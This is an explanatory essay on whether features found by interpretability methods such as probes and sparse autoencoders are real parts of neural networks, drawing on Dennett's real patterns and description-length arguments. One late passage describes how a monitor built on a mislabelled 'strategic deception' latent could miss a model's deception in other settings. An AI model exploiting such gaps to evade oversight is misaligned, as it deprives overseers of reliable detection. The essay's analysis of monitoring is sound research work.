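# Realism and Instrumentalism about Features in Neural Networks

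## Features, probes and sparse autoencoders

Mechanistic interpretability is the field that studies the internal computations of neural networks. Its researchers search the numbers inside a trained network, such as a large language model, for units that correspond to something a person can name, like a landmark, a language, a security hole in a piece of code, or deception. They call these units features. Realists hold that features belong to the network and that a good method discovers them. Instrumentalists hold that features belong to the researcher's description of the network and are worth keeping only because they help to predict or control its behaviour. Philosophers of science have long had a similar debate about electrons and other things that nobody can observe directly.

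Whether realism or instrumentalism is correct matters for safety, because an auditor who finds no active unit for deception in a model learns something different on each view. The arguments are mostly about the output of a few methods, so they are hard to follow without knowing how those methods work.

### Activations and directions

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them using weights set during training, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes on a new list. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it produces one list per token, called the token's activation. In transformers, the design behind current language models, each layer adds its result to a running total called the residual stream, and researchers often study the activations there.

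Real activations have hundreds or thousands of entries, but suppose a toy layer has three. The token "pont", French for bridge, might produce the activation (3.1, 3.9, 2.0) in a French sentence, and some token in an English sentence might produce (2.0, −1.0, 3.0). Each activation is a point in three-dimensional space. A direction is a line through the origin of that space, which can be written as a vector of length 1, such as (0.6, 0.8, 0). Multiplying the activation and this vector entry by entry and adding the products gives how far the activation reaches along the direction. For "pont" this is 0.6 × 3.1 + 0.8 × 3.9 + 0 × 2.0 = 4.98, and for the English token it is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. If French tokens in general score high and other tokens score low, the direction tracks French, even if none of the three numbers does so alone.

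### Probes

A researcher who already knows which property to look for usually finds such a direction by training a probe, a small classifier. She collects activations for many tokens and labels each token French or not French. The probe computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries, adds a constant and converts the result into a probability. Training adjusts the weights and the constant to fit the labels as closely as possible, and the researcher then measures accuracy on tokens held back from training. This kind of probe is linear, and its weights form a vector that gives the direction.

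High accuracy means that a weighted sum can extract the information from the activations, but it doesn't show that the network uses that information. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that the information may be left over from earlier processing and not read by any later layer. Or the probe may have learned something correlated with the label, as word frequency is with part of speech. A flexible enough probe can also memorise the labels. One check is to train the same probe on random labels and subtract that accuracy from the accuracy on the true labels. An accuracy of 95% on the true labels shows very little if the probe also gets 90% on random ones.

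Accuracy also depends on how the researcher labels the data. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that other researchers had trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62 to 75% accuracy. Probes for whether the piece was "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, reached 99%, although only the labels had changed. So a probe may fail simply because the researcher chose the wrong property, and probing can't find a property that nobody thought to test for.

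### The linear representation hypothesis and superposition

The general claim behind all this is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent properties as directions in activation space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) popularized the idea and split it into two claims. The first is that an activation decomposes into features that can be understood separately, and the second is that each feature has its own direction. If two features are present with strengths 2 and 5, the activation is twice the first direction plus five times the second. The features can be very complicated functions of the text, since only the step from features to activation has to be linear. The paper's main argument for expecting this is that every layer begins by taking weighted sums, so in a single step it can pick up anything that lies along a direction.

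The best-known early evidence that networks represent properties as directions comes from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for single words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". This evidence is patchy, since Lee and colleagues note that one popular set of embeddings solved 75% of such analogies on one test but under 30% on a larger one. They also counted 447 papers from 2025 that use the phrase "linear representation hypothesis", up from two in 2022, and found that many of these papers assume the hypothesis to justify their tools without testing it. It is hard to deny that some properties have directions, but the strong feature hypothesis, that directions account for everything a network computes, is far more open to doubt.

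A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, but a language model presumably has to keep track of far more properties than its layers have dimensions. The proposed solution is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. This is possible because the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with d. The overlap causes interference, because an activation that contains one feature also appears to contain a little of its neighbours. If features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, two neighbours seldom occur together and interference stays low.

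Elhage and colleagues showed this happening in a very small network. They trained it to compress five artificial features into two numbers and then reconstruct all five. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

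Overlap need not spoil the reading. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) illustrates this with overlapping directions for "cat" and "happy". Put cat at (1, 0) and happy at (0.6, 0.8), and let an activation contain 2 of cat and 1 of happy, which makes (2.6, 0.8). Its component along the cat direction is 2.6, which is too much. But the vector (1, −0.75) is perpendicular to happy, and reading with that gives 2.6 − 0.6 = 2, exactly right. The best vector for reading a feature is therefore not always the direction along which the network stores it. (Exact readings like this stop being possible once there are more features than dimensions, and then some noise remains.)

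It is still an open question whether large language models use superposition. The usual evidence is that single neurons, the individual entries of certain layers, respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) found one that responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Superposition would explain this, but a toy case in the same paper shows that it isn't the only explanation. In the toy case, a network has a single on-off neuron and faces four equally common situations, each of which calls for a different next word. If the neuron switches on for only one situation, the network gets that word right and has to guess among three the rest of the time, for an average prediction error of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it switches on for two of the four, the network always guesses between two words, and the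 error is ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron even without superposition.

### Sparse autoencoders

If activations are sums of a few directions out of a large stock, it should be possible to recover the stock from the activations alone, without labels. That is dictionary learning, and the sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the tool that most researchers use for it. An SAE is a separate network with only two layers, which they train on the activations of the network under study. For each activation x it looks for an approximation

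x ≈ z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ,

or x ≈ Σ zᵢaᵢ for short. The vectors aᵢ are the dictionary's directions, and the number zᵢ, which is never negative, gives the amount of each. The dictionary size m is usually several times d. The number of zᵢ above zero for a given activation is k, and it should be small. Each of the m units is a latent. (Working versions also add a constant vector, which I leave out here for simplicity's sake.)

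The computation has two steps. The encoder forms, for each latent, its own weighted sum of the entries of x, adds a constant and replaces any negative result with zero. That gives the zᵢ. The decoder multiplies each direction aᵢ by its zᵢ and adds everything up, which gives the reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts both steps to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over a great many activations:

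‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ‖aᵢ‖.

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, whose weight λ the researcher picks. Without the length ‖aᵢ‖, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the zᵢ and lengthening the directions to compensate. Penalising k itself would be more natural, but a count provides no useful gradient for training. The penalty also pushes down all the amounts, including those of latents that should be active. Some newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest encoder results, with k fixed in advance.

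The activation of "pont" is (3.1, 3.9, 2.0), and a dictionary might contain five unit-length directions. These are a₁ = (1, 0, 0), a₂ = (0, 1, 0), a₃ = (0, 0, 1), a₄ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and a₅ = (0, 0.6, 0.8). If the encoder's weights for latent 4 are (1, 0.5, 0) with a constant of −0.05, then z₄ = 3.1 + 1.95 − 0.05 = 5. If its weights for latent 1 are (1, −1, 0) with no constant, the result is −0.8, which becomes zero. If latent 3 comes out at 2 and the other two at zero, the decoder computes 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2 × (0, 0, 1) = (3, 4, 2), which is close to the original activation. Here m = 5 and k = 2. With λ = 0.1, this description compares with two alternatives as follows.

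| Active latents | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 only (amount 5) | (3, 4, 0) | 4.02 | 0.50 | 4.52 |
| 3 and 4 (amounts 2 and 5) | (3, 4, 2) | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 1, 2 and 3 (amounts 3.1, 3.9 and 2) | (3.1, 3.9, 2.0) | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The last row reconstructs the activation perfectly but doesn't have the lowest loss. With a λ of 0.001 it would, even though the activation is the same. Much of the later dispute arises because the best-scoring decomposition depends on λ.

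The method became prominent through two papers from the AI company Anthropic. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues applied it to a one-layer language model, splitting the activations of 512 neurons into dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents, trained on 8 billion activations. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest dictionary, roughly 65% of the latents were dead, meaning that they did not activate on any token in a sample of ten million.

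### How latents get their names

Latent 4 in the toy dictionary has only a number so far, because SAE training doesn't use labels such as "French". To name a latent, researchers collect the texts on which it is most active and look for what they have in common. Templeton and colleagues found that latent 31,164,353 in their largest dictionary was most active almost entirely on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. It was more weakly active on references to other things, including other bridges and tourist attractions.

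Describing millions of latents requires automation. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) uses a procedure in which the language model GPT-4o-mini receives passages with the activating token marked and writes a description of the latent. The model then receives the description and new passages, a few that activate the latent and others picked at random, and predicts which ones activate it. The description's score depends on how accurate these predictions are.

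A label that scores well on a test is still a hypothesis about the latent. If the test uses randomly chosen passages for contrast, which are easy to rule out, "French text" might score well for a latent that responds only to French recipes. A label can also miss exceptions. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), a latent that looked like a detector for words starting with S did not activate on "short", where a latent for that particular word was active instead. Looking at the latent's top examples would not reveal this, because they include only text that activates it. Templeton and colleagues found it harder to measure whether a latent responds to *all* the text its label covers than whether the label fits the text it responds to. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) treat a label based only on selected examples as weak evidence.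 They put more trust in a label that predicts activity on unseen text, and most in one that also holds up against near misses and deliberate counterexamples. These labels describe only the inputs a latent responds to. Researchers test its effect on the network's output separately by steering, which means changing how active the latent is and observing what the model writes.

### What "feature" means

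"Feature" has at least two meanings in the literature. It can mean a property of the input, such as the colour red or a dog's snout, or the part of the network that responds to that property. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay by a philosopher, points out that prominent papers switch between the two meanings, and suggests borrowing a distinction from the philosophy of mind. A representation's content is what it is about, such as the territory a map shows, and its vehicle is the thing in the system that carries that content, such as the map's ink.

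Even authors who notice the problem have trouble defining a feature. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions. A feature could be any function of the input, but then "cat plus car" would count as much as "cat". It could be any property that humans understand, but a network that predicts how proteins fold may well rely on chemical structure that nobody has a concept for. They loosely adopt the third definition, that a feature is a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They concede that this is slightly circular. It also makes claims about the network being studied depend on a larger network that may never exist. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, instead define features as the fundamental units of a network's representations, which cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors.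 Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and has a causal bearing on it. These last two definitions both locate features inside the network, but a unit could easily meet one and fail the other.

From here on, "feature" means a unit that someone claims exists in the network itself. "Latent" means one unit of an SAE's dictionary, with its encoder weights and its direction, whether or not it matches anything in the network. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Many papers, including both of Anthropic's, call latents "features" or "SAE features", which suggests that SAEs are already known to find units that exist in the network. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description",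 though they thought that the recurrence of similar latents across models pointed to "some existence beyond individual models".

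## What realists and instrumentalists about features claim

Bricken and colleagues ask whether models are composed of features or whether features are only a convenient description. This is several questions at once, because someone who calls features real may be making any of five claims, and evidence for one may not settle the next.

### Five claims

The most modest claim is independence, that the structure is in the network whether or not anyone runs an SAE on it. Suppose the activations of a three-dimensional layer are spread evenly over a flat disc. The flatness is a fact about the network, and any decent method will find it. Describing a point's position on the disc takes two axes, but because the points are evenly spread, no pair of axes is better than the same pair rotated by 30 degrees. Independence therefore holds for the disc, but uniqueness, the claim that there is one correct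 decomposition into units, does not.

Completeness is the claim that the list of units leaves nothing out. If the toy layer gains a fourth number that is zero for most tokens and positive for French ones, the data single out one direction for French, but a dictionary that contains only this direction omits the whole disc. Real dictionaries could have a similar gap. Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries left up to about a third of the variance unexplained, and that part might lie outside the dictionary even if every latent were exactly right.

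The claim of use is that the network's later computations depend on the units. Even a complete list can include units for which this is false. In the earlier toy dictionary, latents 3 and 4 together reconstruct "pont" almost exactly. If every later layer multiplies the third entry of the activation by zero, the reconstruction still needs latent 3, but no later computation depends on it.

Last, a label may be wrong even if the model uses the unit it names. In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, describes latents he found in small language models that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural. The models seemed to rely on these latents in sentences with relative clauses. But the texts that most strongly activated them suggested something narrower, so a label based on those texts would have been misleading.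 *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction between a representation's vehicle and its content.

### The strong feature hypothesis

Smith's main worry is that researchers move from the modest claims to the ambitious ones without noticing. He distinguishes a weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, that networks represent as directions some or many of the features they use, from a strong form, that they represent all or nearly all of them that way. He considered the weak form well supported, though he later made the more cautious claim that one can often find examples. He considered the strong form speculative, because finding many directions doesn't show that there is nothing else to find.

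He identifies a further assumption, monosemanticity, which is that each direction stands for a single thing that a person can understand in isolation. The strong form could be true even if this assumption is false. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times needs a variable to count the repetitions. If a network kept such a count along a direction, the count would not correspond to any property of the text, and a researcher could understand the direction only by working out the whole procedure. An automated labeller that relies on the activating text would probably give it a poor score. It is also unclear what counts as a single thing. "Dog" seems to qualify, but it is less clear whether "greyhound" does.

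The strong feature hypothesis combines the strong form with monosemanticity. It holds that a large enough catalogue of labelled directions completely describes the network. Smith doubts that many researchers would defend this explicitly, but he thinks some research plans depend on it, such as the proposal to check that each of a model's features is safe.

Smith objects that a bigger catalogue can be worse. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes with three directions for colours and three for shapes. A large SAE might learn nine latents, one for each combination, such as "red circle", and miss the six directions that the network combines. With enough latents, it could have one for every activation in the data, and this catalogue would be complete but uninformative. Another objection is that the catalogue may not explain much. From a latent for Arabic, we can learn that the network has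 detected the language, but not how. Smith also argues that a network can have some knowledge without explicitly representing it.

In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident and called the hypothesis wrong. He said the view, which he also called "SAE realism", had once been extremely widespread but was now much less so. People still found SAEs valuable for exploring a model, he said, but less as a way to find its true variables. These are his impressions of his own field, not survey results.

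### The Explanatory View Hypothesis

A realist about features doesn't have to accept the strong feature hypothesis. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defends the Explanatory View Hypothesis, that neural networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract and understand. The ideal explanation, which the paper calls the "ur-explanation", accounts for the network's behaviour on some range of inputs in terms of the internal structures it learned. A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that it predicts the network's activations at every layer, not only its outputs. A long table of sums could give the same answers as a network that adds by carrying digits, but it would be a bad account of how the network gets them.

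Realists hold that features are the variables of the network's computation, and that researchers have to posit and discover them as physicists did subatomic particles. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require a mechanistic explanation to refer to real things. For example, the claim that the aether pushed a bottle, which pushed a pen off the desk, gives a step-by-step cause, but it fails as an explanation because there is no aether. They conclude that "we ought to be realists about features, as variables of computation", and that the ur-explanation is unique.

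Realists do not claim that features must be directions, so a loop counter or something more complicated would qualify. They also accept that every method relies on assumptions, since these may be true or false of the network. Anyone who trains an SAE assumes that features are sparse and linear, and anyone who keeps only the k largest encoder outputs also assumes that a feature is seldom both weak and important.

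Uniqueness is the part they support least. Two explanations that predict the same activations are equally faithful by their definition, whatever units each one uses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves describe an extreme case, a complete log of the arithmetic that the network performs on an input. It matches every activation perfectly and doesn't mention a single feature. They call it a poor explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating, which is fair, but then conciseness is doing the selecting, and they also hold that the right level of detail depends on what the researcher wants to do. A realist still has to say why the most concise description should be the network's own. (The philosopher Daniel Dennett's answer is that compression is itself a mark of what is real.)

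### Two kinds of instrumentalism

An instrumentalist can use SAEs and accept every measurement researchers have made with them, but she doesn't think a latent's usefulness shows that the network contains a corresponding unit.

An instrumentalist might regard features as useful fictions. Knowing that "the average household has 2.4 people" helps when planning a town, though no household contains 2.4 people. Likewise, "the model has a feature for French" could be literally false and still help someone predict what the model will write.

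An instrumentalist might instead be agnostic about features. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen held that a scientific theory has to be right only about what people can observe. A physicist can accept the theory of electrons and work with it without believing or denying that electrons exist. Similarly, an agnostic about features would accept a dictionary because it gets activations and outputs right, without taking a position on whether anything in the network corresponds to its latents.

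Researchers can read every weight and activation in a neural network exactly, change any of them and rerun the experiment with identical results, so it is odd to call anything in the network unobservable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this access to that of a physicist who could see and move every particle in the universe. But a layer has infinitely many directions, and researchers can measure each activation along any of them. They have to infer which directions are the units in which the network computes. An agnostic can therefore believe all the measurements and suspend judgement about the features. This position is weaker than van Fraassen's in one respect, because whether later layers treat a direction differently from its neighbours is a mathematical fact about the weights that researchers could in principle work out.

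Interpretability researchers usually express instrumentalism without the philosophical vocabulary. *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the view that SAEs are a good tool for describing and manipulating activations but not a uniquely principled one. Williams and colleagues likewise want researchers to judge decompositions by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention, rather than by how well they mirror the "real" structure. They appeal to biology, where some scientists study organs and others study molecules, and neither level is the only true one. This is a good argument against uniqueness but a much weaker one against independence, since organs and molecules both exist.

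### The argument from success

The best-known argument for realism in the philosophy of science is that the success of our theories in predicting new observations would be a miracle if the theories were far from the truth. The argument applies to latents as follows.

1. Latents are successful. Their labels predict which new texts activate them, steering with them changes the output in the expected way, and similar latents turn up in separately trained networks.
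2. If latents correspond at least roughly to units in the network, this success is what one would expect.
3. If they don't, it is a remarkable coincidence.
4. No other explanation of the success is as good.
5. So latents probably correspond, at least roughly, to units in the network.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply the argument first to networks and then to explanations of them. Networks make accurate predictions about data they were not trained on, so their internal structure probably corresponds to structure in the world. If a researcher's explanation predicts a network's activations at every layer, the explanation probably corresponds to that network's internal structure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also add a condition about interventions, taken from earlier work on representation. Activations represent French, for example, only if a probe can detect French in them, removing that information makes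 the network worse at its task, and inserting it into the activations of an English text makes the network more likely to mistake the text for French.

Few explanations meet this standard. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give as an example the explanation of a network that does modular arithmetic, the kind used for hours on a clock, and concede that some other explanations do less well layer by layer. Likewise, the Alignment Forum post *Or, partly against discussion about generic "features" in mechanistic interpretability* gives only features from toy models trained on algorithmic tasks as definite examples of true computational primitives. For large language models, premise 1 is true only in a looser sense.

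The step from premise 3 to the conclusion can also fail even if latents pass every test. Suppose that only one in a hundred of the decompositions a method could return matches the network, that matching ones always pass the tests, and that one in ten of the others passes by luck. Of 1,000 decompositions, the 10 that match will pass, but so will 99 of the other 990. A decomposition that passes then has a 10 in 109 chance of being right, about 9%. Inferring that a decomposition is probably right because it passes would be an example of the base rate fallacy. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that an early formal version of the miracle argument contained this fallacy and that a later one avoids it. For latents, the strength of the inference depends heavily on how many wrong decompositions would pass.

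### The argument from underdetermination

Instrumentalists think that a great many would. Their argument also has a standard form.

1. Many different decompositions fit the same activations about equally well.
2. The only evidence for a decomposition is how well it fits.
3. When incompatible descriptions fit the evidence equally well, the evidence gives no reason to believe one of them and not the others.
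4. So nobody has reason to believe that a particular decomposition is the network's own, and researchers should choose whichever is most useful.

The "pont" toy example gives some support to premise 1, since the winning description changed with the sparsity weight λ. A weekend experiment in *stefanhex's Shortform*, a series of LessWrong posts, gives more. It used K-means, which sorts activations into groups and replaces each one with its group's average, so no directions are added together. K-means explained 72 to 87% of the variance in the activations, comparable to basic SAEs but less than better ones. stefanhex regarded the result as evidence neither for nor against SAEs, but it shows that a high percentage of explained variance doesn't prove that activations are sums of sparse features.

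Premise 2 is harder to defend, because researchers have the weights as well as the activations. Two dictionaries that reconstruct the activations equally well may differ greatly in how simply they describe what the next layer does with them. Even if all the premises were true, they would show only that the choice of features is not unique. The activations could still have structure that doesn't depend on that choice, as the disc is flat whichever axes are used to describe it.

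### The network that draws giraffes

A thought experiment from LessWrong causes trouble for both arguments. A network draws animals on request. Its first thirty layers process the request and reduce it to fifty numbers, such as size, furriness and length of tail. The next thirty layers use those numbers to draw, and they do nothing with the concept "giraffe". A researcher now trains an SAE on activations from the second half, using requests for far more than fifty kinds of animal. It would probably report latents for "giraffe" and "elephant", and in a larger dictionary "fat giraffe", because the sparsity penalty favours one active latent per picture over fifty. (This is a guess about what an SAE would do. It isn't an experimental result.)

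The giraffe latent would do well on every test in the argument from success. Its label would predict which requests activate it. Adding its direction to the activations would push the fifty numbers towards the values for a giraffe, so the network would draw something more like one. A second network trained on the same animals might well yield a giraffe latent. But the drawing layers use size and furriness. The latent succeeds because giraffes form a cluster in the data. This is another good explanation of its success, so premise 4 is false.

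The argument from underdetermination is no stronger. The animals and the fifty numbers both describe the activations, but there are good reasons to prefer the numbers. The drawing layers take size and furriness as inputs, which a researcher could in principle learn from the weights. If she set the fifty numbers to suit a unicorn, the network would draw one, even if it had never encountered a unicorn in training and the first thirty layers could not produce those settings. She would have no reason to expect this if she described the activations only with a catalogue of known animals.

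One commenter on the forum replied that language models are not much like this network. They perform a huge number of tasks but only about one at a time, so their activity really is sparse across tasks. An SAE also has a limited number of latents to spread over all those tasks, so using fifty latents for the attributes of animals might give a lower overall loss than using a thousand for the animals themselves. If so, the danger is greatest when the dictionary is large compared with the variety of things the model does.

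Lucius Bushnaq's later version, in *The features a model thinks in*, is harder for a realist to deal with. Here a language model has a thousand features for animals and fifty for attributes, all within the same fifty-dimensional part of the activation space. Some of its circuits, meaning small groups of connections that do one job, look up facts about elephants and read the elephant direction. Others work out that a furry animal is a problem for people with allergies, and read the furriness direction. So all 1,050 features are directions, and the model uses every one. If fᵢ and gⱼ are the directions for animals and attributes, and cᵢ and bⱼ the amounts, the activation x is

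x = Σ cᵢfᵢ = Σ bⱼgⱼ,

with a thousand terms in the first sum and fifty in the second. A dictionary with both sets of features would add up to 2x. Halving every amount repairs the total, but the amounts are then no longer the ones that the circuits read. A circuit that depends only on "elephant" would seem to get half its input from the elephant latent and the other half from fifty attributes.

The example relies on the difference between reading features from an activation and building the activation out of them. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* points out that researchers have often treated the two as equivalent. In Bushnaq's model, all 1,050 features can be read from an activation, but the activation cannot be built out of them.

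Some readers objected that an elephant in this model is only a bundle of attributes, and that the attributes are the real units, because the model can't represent an elephant without its size and greyness. Bushnaq replied that by the same reasoning the real units of any network would be its individual neurons, which are useless for understanding it. The readers required that a unit be able to vary independently of the others, while Bushnaq required only that some part of the computation read it.

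The LessWrong post that described SAEs as a tool also proposes a test for telling units of the network, which it calls model-features, from products of the method, which it calls SAE-features. These correspond to "features" and "latents" here. A model-feature should be a property of the weights, and a researcher should be able to recognise it without the full dataset. If developers train a model on text that excludes Wikipedia, and a researcher then trains an SAE on the model's activations for text that includes it, the SAE may well find a latent for Wikipedia's citation format, although nothing in the model's training would have led it to set aside a direction for that format.

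This kind of mistake could matter a great deal to someone monitoring a model for deception. The post gives the hypothetical example of a model that plays Civilization and Risk, and an SAE with a latent that researchers label "strategic deception". The model actually uses a broader feature for power dynamics, and deceptive moves in these two games happen to cluster along one direction. Monitoring this latent would miss deception that arises from the broader feature in other settings. The post proposes a test in which a researcher gets five real latents and five made-up ones with similar properties, and tries to pick out the real ones from the model alone, with at most one prompt. Some experiments suggest that SAE directions have unusual effects on a model, but the author was unsure whether that would be enough to distinguish them from an arbitrary decomposition.

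## Real patterns: compression as a test of reality

An SAE returns latents whatever activations it is trained on, so a realist needs a way to tell real units from artifacts of the method. Dennett proposed a test that might work, although he was writing about beliefs. People predict each other's behaviour well by attributing beliefs and desires to one another, yet nobody has found a belief in the brain the way anatomists find a blood vessel. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) argued that beliefs are real because they are patterns, and that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data.

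### Bar codes and lost socks

Dennett had earlier compared beliefs to centres of gravity. One philosopher objected that centres of gravity are only useful fictions, and another that they are perfectly real. Dennett responded by defining his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that contains every sock he has ever lost. Its definition is as precise as that of a centre of gravity, and if abstract points exist at all, so does this one. But engineers use centres of gravity to work out whether a crane will tip over, while the lost sock center doesn't help predict anything. Every direction in activation space likewise exists in the sense that anyone can write down its coordinates, so realists and instrumentalists must disagree about something else.

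To explain what makes some abstract objects better than others, Dennett printed six black-and-white pictures, which he called frames. Each has ten rows of ninety dots. The same program produced all six by printing alternating runs of ten black and ten white dots along each row, which makes five black bars, and adding random errors. One frame is almost clean, and the noisiest looks like static.

Suppose someone has to send a frame to a friend. She can send the bit map, which lists each dot as black or white and takes 900 bits, or she can state the rule for the bars and list the exceptions. Naming one dot out of 900 takes about 10 bits, so with nine wrong dots the list takes about 90 bits, plus a little for the rule. By Dennett's criterion, a pattern exists in the data if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

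The word "some" is important. In two of the frames a quarter of the dots are noise. If that means 225 wrong dots, listing them one by one would take 2,250 bits, far more than the bit map. But information theory gives a lower figure for the best possible code. If a share p of the dots is wrong, saying which ones takes on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per dot. For p = ¼ this is 0.81, or about 730 bits for the frame, so the bars are a real pattern there too. For p = ½ it is exactly 1, and knowing the rule saves nothing.

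Dennett argues that naming the frames A to F and sending one letter would not be real compression, because a system of names has to cover every frame that might come up, and there are so many possible frames of 900 dots that the longest names would need 900 bits. He also points out that a real pattern can be invisible. If a noisy frame were rewritten as hexadecimal digits, hardly anyone would notice the bars, but they would still be in the data. His criterion therefore supports the claim of independence, that structure can be there whether or not anyone looks for it.

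### From gliders to beliefs

Dennett's next example is John Conway's Game of Life, which runs on a grid of square cells that are either on or off. At each tick, a cell with exactly two "on" neighbours out of eight stays as it is, a cell with exactly three is on, and every other cell is off. One arrangement of five cells, the glider, reappears every four ticks, one cell further along a diagonal. The cells never move, and the rule contains nothing about movement. But anyone who thinks in terms of gliders can predict that after 400 ticks the shape will be 100 cells further along the diagonal, provided nothing gets in its way.

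Engineers could in principle build a chess-playing computer out of gliders and similar shapes, using about ten trillion cells. An observer could predict what the grid will do by applying the rule to every cell for hundreds of thousands of ticks, or by working out White's best move. The second method will sometimes fail, because the program may play badly or stray debris may break the machine, but it takes far less work. Dennett thinks talk of beliefs is useful for the same reason.

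Dennett places his view among five positions on whether beliefs are real, ordered from most to least realist. Jerry Fodor's "industrial-strength Realism" holds that beliefs are real only if matching structures exist in the brain, written in a language of thought. Donald Davidson's regular-strength realism comes next, followed by Dennett's own mild realism. Richard Rorty holds that the pattern is only in the eye of the beholder, and Paul Churchland holds that there are no beliefs and that neuroscience will replace the vocabulary of ordinary psychology. Dennett objects to Rorty that people can win bets with ordinary psychology, whereas astrologers make money only by selling their patterns to others. He objects to Churchland that a neural description might predict more and still be so cumbersome that it hardly improves on the bit map.

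The strong feature hypothesis resembles Fodor's position because it requires an explicit item in the network for each piece of knowledge attributed to it. A mild realist would require only that talk of a "French feature" make the activations much easier to describe and predict.

### Stricter criteria

A description can meet Dennett's criterion by being shorter than the bit map for the data already collected, yet fail on new data. The philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross therefore proposed a stricter version in their 2007 book *Every Thing Must Go*. Roughly, a real pattern must be projectible, meaning that it supports predictions about cases beyond those in which someone found it. It must also not be redundant, meaning that no other pattern provides the same information more efficiently. "Bars of ten dots" meets both conditions. "Bars of ten dots in frames that Dennett printed on a Tuesday"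 shortens the description of those frames, but it is redundant because it adds nothing to the general pattern.

A dictionary that compresses only the activations in its training set would fail the first requirement. The second is harder to apply, because whether a feature is redundant can depend on whether we are describing the activations or the computation. In Bushnaq's imagined model of animals and attributes, the fifty attributes already fix every activation, so the elephant direction looks redundant in a description of the activations. But some of the model's circuits read the elephant direction, and a description of those circuits would be longer without it.

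In "Really Real Patterns", Millhouse (2021) shifts attention to the interpretation, the procedure that takes someone from the physical system to the pattern. A system instantiates a pattern well if a short computer program can carry out a faithful interpretation. Someone with a long enough list of dots to flip could "interpret" pure static as a perfect bar code, but the bar code would come from the list rather than the static. Millhouse offers this as a more firmly realist criterion than Dennett's. For a network, it would favour properties that a simple probe can read over those that only a huge, specially trained decoder can extract.

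### What a dictionary costs in bits

Statisticians have a version of this idea called the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978. Under this principle, the preferred model is the one that minimizes the combined length of two messages, one describing the model and the other describing the data with the model's help. For an SAE, the model is the dictionary.

In a hypothetical layer with 1,000 coordinates, each stored at 8 bits, the bit map takes 8,000 bits per token. The dictionary has 16,384 latents, of which 64 are active on each token. Identifying one active latent takes 14 bits and recording its activation takes another 8, so the active latents take 64 × 22 = 1,408 bits per token. The receiver also needs the dictionary itself, which is 16,384 × 1,000 × 8 bits, or about 131 bits per token when spread over a sample of a million tokens. The total is about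 1,539 bits per token.

That gives the receiver only an approximation of the activation. So that the receiver can recover it exactly, the sender also transmits the residual, the difference between the activation and its reconstruction. The numbers in the residual are smaller, so they need fewer bits. If the dictionary explains a share R of the variance, each coordinate's spread shrinks to √(1 − R) times its original size, which saves ½ log₂(1/(1 − R)) bits per coordinate.

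| Variance explained | Bits saved per token | Cost of the code | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,161 | 1,539 | −378 |
| 88% | 1,529 | 1,539 | −10 |
| 95% | 2,161 | 1,539 | +622 |

The break-even point is a little above 88%. Below it, this code gives no reason to call the dictionary a real pattern in the activations, even if its labels look sensible. At 95%, the full description is still only about 8% shorter than the bit map.

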